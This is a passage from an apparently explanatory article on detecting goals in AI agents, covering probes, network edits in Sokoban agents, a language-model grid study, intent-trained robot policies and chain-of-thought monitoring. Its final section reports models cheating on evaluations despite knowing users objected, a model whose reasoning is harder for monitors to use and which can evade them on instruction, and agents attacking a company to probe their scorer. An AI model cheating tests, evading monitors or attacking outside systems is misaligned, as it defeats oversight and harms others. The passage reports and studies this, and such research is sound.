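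How many goals are needed depends on the environment. With finitely many states and random transitions, the goals must in general be varied enough to distinguish every possible probability distribution over next states. If transitions are deterministic, one goal is usually enough. The value of an action then depends on a single next state, which we can identify unless another state has the same combined reward and future value. Yau and colleagues' two-branch example has such a tie, so in deterministic environments the ambiguity they describe is more of a special case than their theorem suggests.

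In experiments, Letcher and colleagues recovered an almost perfect model of a small building with four rooms. They needed one goal when movement was deterministic, four when wind disturbed it, and 20 when the agent might be teleported. They also extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to four positions. New policies trained only inside that model were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, although the original agent had never had a goal concerning speed.

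### A model without a goal

These results weaken the objection that model-free agents cannot foresee the effects of their actions. If such an agent is competent at enough goals, its policy contains the information needed to predict those effects. But Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. For example, a robot's choices might imply that a door opens 60% of the time even if the robot never calculates that figure.

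A recovered model may also fail to show which variables influence which, information that the causal test of intention requires. A transition function gives the probability that a lamp and a warning bell will both be on at the next step, but it usually doesn't show whether the lamp triggers the bell or the reverse. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal at every goal in its environment without knowing these causal relations.

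If we measure competence by actual success, a competent agent cannot be badly wrong about the transitions that matter to its goals. To allow for mistaken agents, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent is competent according to *its own* model. The procedure then recovers that model. If the hospital had repaired the doors since the robot's training, we would learn that the robot still expected them to jam. However, we would have to assume that the robot was pursuing the goals we gave it, because if it preferred to fail, we would mistake that preference for a strange belief about the doors.

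Even an accurate world model does not show what the agent is trying to do when nobody gives it a goal. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems: planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a model, and their own procedure finds a model from a policy and a goal. Because we supply the goal in every question their procedure puts to the agent, the answers cannot show which goal the agent would choose for itself.

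Suppose two delivery robots are equally competent at every goal we give them, but when given no instructions, one takes medicine to patients and the other takes it to empty rooms. Both would make the same bets about the doors, so we would recover the same model from each. Similarly, Letcher and colleagues found that agents trained to reach positions with a simulated car and agents trained to reach speeds contained nearly identical models.

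If we then watch each robot act without instructions and use the recovered model to infer its reward function, we are doing inverse reinforcement learning again, and several reward functions may fit what we see. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that a world model guides the agent. They regard these bounds as a theoretical limit on what we can learn from behavioural data alone.

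## Looking for goals inside trained networks

Querying a policy can recover its model of the environment but not its goal, and its observed behaviour is usually consistent with several goals. Some researchers therefore look for the goal inside the network. To test a candidate goal, they first show that they can decode it, or read it from the network's internal activity. Then they change that activity and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected if the candidate is correct.

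### Reading activity and changing it

To decode a goal, researchers record a network's activity in many situations and label each recording with what they hope to find, such as the room the agent later entered. They then train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activity. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

score(k) = w_k · g

where g is the list of activity values and w_k is a list of weights learned from the examples. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. To intervene, researchers can add w_k to g, which raises the score for k by w_k · w_k, and let the network continue from the altered activity.

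Suppose the delivery robot's policy is a small network whose activity depends on whether the sensor reads left or right. A probe could predict the patient's room from this activity with 80% accuracy, because the sensor is right that often. Swapping the probe's two answers would predict the *empty* room just as accurately, so decoding doesn't show which room the robot wants. The network might also carry information that never affects its choices, such as the colour of the floor, and a probe could decode that too. A powerful probe may even compute an answer that the network never does.

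Intervening on the network removes part of this doubt. If we replace the activity for a left reading with the activity for a right one and the robot turns right, the activity evidently affects its choice. But an edit can also break a network by putting it into a state that never occurs naturally. A good experiment therefore needs a specific prediction of what the agent will do and a control edit of about the same size.

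Early work only decoded information about goals from a network's activity. In *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2018, published 2022), Matiisen and colleagues trained agents to spread out over several landmarks. Linear probes on one agent's activity could predict which landmarks the other agents would end up covering. But the agents had developed preferences for particular landmarks, which made them worse at coordinating with unfamiliar partners, so the probes may have partly detected the habits of one team.

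In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. Eleven of its channels, which are sheets of activity laid out like the maze, tracked where the cheese was, and the researchers could partly redirect the agent by changing them. They also found that the network pursued different goals in different contexts, so the cheese channels did not represent all of its goals.

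### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and it helps to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by a model-free method. The network has three layers, each with activity laid out like the board, and it runs through all of them three times before every move.

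Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network might plan with two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". Their probes used only the network's 32 activity values at a square to predict both facts about it, and did so far better than probes given the board instead of the network's activity. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions.

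They built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. To intervene, they added the probe's "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random weights |
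|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the random edits to walking had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some of these edits must have redirected the agent quite well. The contrast is clearest for the edits to box-pushing in layer 3. Whenever an edit succeeded, the agent still solved the level, so the edit had changed how the agent reached its goal but not the goal itself.

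In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they did not need probes to study a similar network. Of its 96 channels, 59 directly represented future movements of the agent or the boxes. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 movement channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

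This result bears on whether a model-free agent can hold on to a plan. Unlike a network without memory, this one stores its plan between steps, and it performs much worse when it loses that plan. Some channels also store moves for later. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel represents the second box's move well before the first box has crossed. This is a kind of persistence, but nothing suggests that the network treats the stored move as settled, which Bratman would require for an intention.

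Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the plan forms. Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path. This erases the path's last steps, so another route can emerge. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks.

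The researchers then edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves. Edits succeeded 86.3% of the time on the box-movement channels and about 99% of the time on the channels that hold only the next action. So the most effective edit was to the channels from which we can learn least about what the agent is trying to achieve. A high success rate shows that a pattern of activity controls behaviour, but a pattern close to the output controls behaviour whatever the agent's goal is.

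The Sokoban results are important to the dispute about model-free agents because they show that a network trained only on reward represents where its pushes will send the boxes and acts on those representations. This comes close to the belief that Duff's account of intention requires. However, the results come from one kind of network in a game where the player can see the whole state. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from another architecture and from a version of PacMan, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

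### A language model crossing a grid

A language model can receive a goal through its prompt, without training on a particular game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a grid written as text, with letters marking the model's position and the goal. The model had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

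The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. In another version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so in every run. When the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The 75% figure is less striking than it looks, because about half of all possible moves on open floor bring an agent closer to any given square.

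Arghal and colleagues next trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly and a small neural network identified 75.7%. The reconstructions usually marked the goal's true square as a goal, but also marked several of its neighbours. The square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. Overall accuracy fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

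They used these maps to look for mistaken beliefs. If the model makes a bad move that would have been good on the decoded map, it may have been pursuing the goal with a wrong idea of where things were. On average, 57.9% of its bad moves were of this kind. This method could help an investigator of the delivery robot distinguish a mistaken belief from the lack of a goal. But the decoded maps explain the model's behaviour less well than the true grid does. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true one. Some of the apparent mistaken beliefs are therefore probably errors the probe made in decoding the map.

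Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before reasoning and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got the next five moves all right at most 7.3% of the time, using activity from before reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak standard, because a probe that had learned only that routes tend to run straight would also beat it. A comparison with probes that see only the board, like the one Bush and colleagues made, would have been more informative.

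Arghal and colleagues intervened on the model by copying activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else into the original run. The results were mostly negative. Copying the activity into any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying it into every layer at once did change the move, both at the words describing the grid and just before the answer. But replacing all the activity at the words describing the grid is equivalent to showing the model a different grid, and replacing all of it just before the answer is close to giving the model a different answer. The probes could read the goal's position from a single layer, but changing that layer did not affect the model's move. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many layers, and they leave the causal link as an open problem.

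The researchers had also planned to hide part of the grid. When they did, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and returned to dead ends it had already seen, and a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also retraced its steps needlessly. They dropped the condition because they could not tell whether the models lacked the ability to reach the goal or were not pursuing it. The study therefore has no internal evidence about agents with a partial view, which need such a test most.

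### Robots with intents trained in

Researchers can train a network to have a state that plays the part of an intention, instead of searching for one. Lee, Mo and Han did this in *Act with Intent* (2026) with robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They cut demonstrations into pieces of about 1.6 seconds. A second model processed each piece and described what it accomplished, and the policy learned to reproduce that model's internal activity from what the robot could observe at the start of the piece. The researchers call the result an intent, meaning the local objective of the upcoming movement.

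They tested the policy on four simulated tasks: putting a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, one block on another and an aubergine in a basket. The table gives the average success rates.

| Policy or edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.5% |
| Extra internal states, but no intent training | 57.0% |
| Training on the final image of each piece instead | 68.0% |
| Intent training | 85.5% |
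| Intent training, intents then set to zero | 45.5% |
| Intent training, task content replaced from another run of the same task | 84.5% |
| Intent training, task content replaced from a different task | 45.2% |
| Intent training, task content replaced by noise | 1.0% |

The fall to 45.5% shows that the policy uses its intents, but it was trained to rely on them. In half of the training updates, information from the camera and the instruction could reach the rest of the action network only through the intents. Training also penalised the network if intents from other examples worked as well as those for the current example. The result is good evidence that designers can install such a state, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary robot policies have one.

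The replacements give stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues changed only the part of the network's activity that distinguishes the tasks, both in the intents and in the predictions derived from them. An edit with content from the same task did almost no harm, so the fall in success to 45.2% must come from what the other edits contained. But this figure measures success only at the original task, and that would fall whether the robot had acquired a new aim or was merely confused. If the edit made the robot reach for the carrot in a scene containing both a spoon and a carrot, that would indicate a new aim rather than confusion.

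There is some evidence that the edits redirect the network rather than just disrupt it. After a replacement, the network's internal prediction of the resulting scene matched the other task's outcome in 78.6% of cases and the original outcome in 0.1%. Lee and colleagues also inserted activity from a late stage of a task throughout a run. In the spoon task, the robot then moved to the towel and pressed down with an empty gripper. This looks more like a false belief that it was already holding the spoon than a new aim. So the state that the network's designers call an intent contains information about progress through the task as well as its goal.

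The intent may also contain much of the instruction. Each task had its own instruction and scene, so a state that summarised either would distinguish the tasks. Lee and colleagues did show that intents are not just summaries of movements, because intents were more similar between two runs with the same objective but different movements than between two runs with similar movements but different objectives. This comparison does not rule out that the intents summarise the instruction. The policy also computes a new intent each time it chooses a movement, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot maintain one through a run.

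### Telling an aim from a means

Suppose we find a pattern of activity in the delivery robot that appears after a left sensor reading, and that sends the robot into the left room whenever we insert it. We have decoded a target and confirmed that it affects behaviour, but the pattern could still represent the sensor reading, a belief about the patient, a subgoal or something the robot wants for its own sake. A hierarchy of policies at least represents subgoals separately, but nothing in an ordinary network marks which of these a pattern represents.

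We can distinguish these possibilities by changing what the robot can achieve by going into the left room. Suppose the robot has seen the sensor point left, believes what nurses tell it, and can also stay in the corridor. Its final aim is for the patient to have the medicine, except in the last row of the table.

| What the pattern stands for | A nurse says the patient has moved to the right room | A nurse says the patient already has the medicine |
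|---|---|---|
| The sensor pointed left | pattern stays, robot goes right | pattern stays, robot stops |
| The patient is on the left | pattern disappears, robot goes right | pattern stays, robot stops |
| Go to the left room, as a means | pattern disappears, robot goes right | pattern disappears, robot stops |
| Be in the left room, as a final aim | pattern stays, robot goes left | pattern stays, robot goes left |

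A network may keep an old pattern after it has stopped mattering, so we should also reinsert the pattern once the patient has received the medicine. The robot should still go into the left room if the pattern stands for a subgoal, but stay where it is if the pattern stands for a reading or a belief.

This adds an examination of the network's internals to the causal test of intention. Arghal and colleagues carried out the behavioural part by removing the door and leaving the key. The model usually, but not always, ignored the key, as it should if it sought the key only to open the door. But they ran their probes only on grids without keys. Decoding the model's target before and after removing the door would show whether the model stopped representing the key as a target, or still did so but usually did not pursue it.

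Changing a subgoal should also have different effects from changing a final aim. Suppose the robot must collect the medicine from the pharmacy on its way. If we change its subgoal from the pharmacy to the linen cupboard, it should go to the cupboard, find no medicine there and then look for another way to complete the delivery. If we change its final aim from delivering the medicine to returning it, its later subgoals should change too. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route and the agent still solved the level, as we would expect from an edit to a means. To test an edit to the end, they would have had to make the network treat a different square as a target and see whether it planned backwards from there.

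All these tests have to include situations that differ from training. For the agents that learned to run past the coin, a probe trained on ordinary levels could not have distinguished "coin" from "right-hand end", because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Similarly, when an agent follows its prompt, a probe that decodes the prompt's goal from the agent's internal activity may have found only a record of the prompt. Researchers learn more when the agent does something else, because they can then check whether the decoded goal matches the instruction or the behaviour.

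### What a model writes before it acts

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers can read this text without a probe and may find a purpose stated outright. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used simple monitoring of these texts to find models that cheated in its tests. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the models were aware that users did not want this and cheated anyway. Behaviour alone could hardly have shown this awareness, since a model that misunderstood the task might have taken the same shortcut.

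Written reasoning can also reveal what an agent is not considering. When Arghal and colleagues hid part of the grid, the models' reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with past moves. This helps explain the needless backtracking better than a lack of interest in the goal would.

But a stated purpose, like any other decoded goal, may be incomplete or have no effect on the action. The reasoning text is also becoming less informative in at least one leading model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI said monitors can use Astra's reasoning substantially less well than GPT-5.6's. The system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* explains this as a decrease in how much incriminating information the reasoning contains when the model misbehaves. An innocent-looking chain of thought from Astra is therefore weaker evidence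 of innocent aims than one from GPT-5.6.

OpenAI adds that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them, so it shows that the model can do this, not that it tends to. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, unrelated text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

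Investigators may still have to rely on such texts. METR's August 2026 investigation attributed the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face mainly to the agents' wish to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. The investigators reconstructed this motive, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

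Researchers can test a purpose stated in a model's reasoning as they could test one in Hippocam's stack, by rewriting it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the stated purpose wasn't guiding the model. If it does, the stated purpose influences the model's actions, but the model may just be following the latest text, as it would follow an instruction. To find out whether the model had the aim before writing it down, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity from before the reasoning began.
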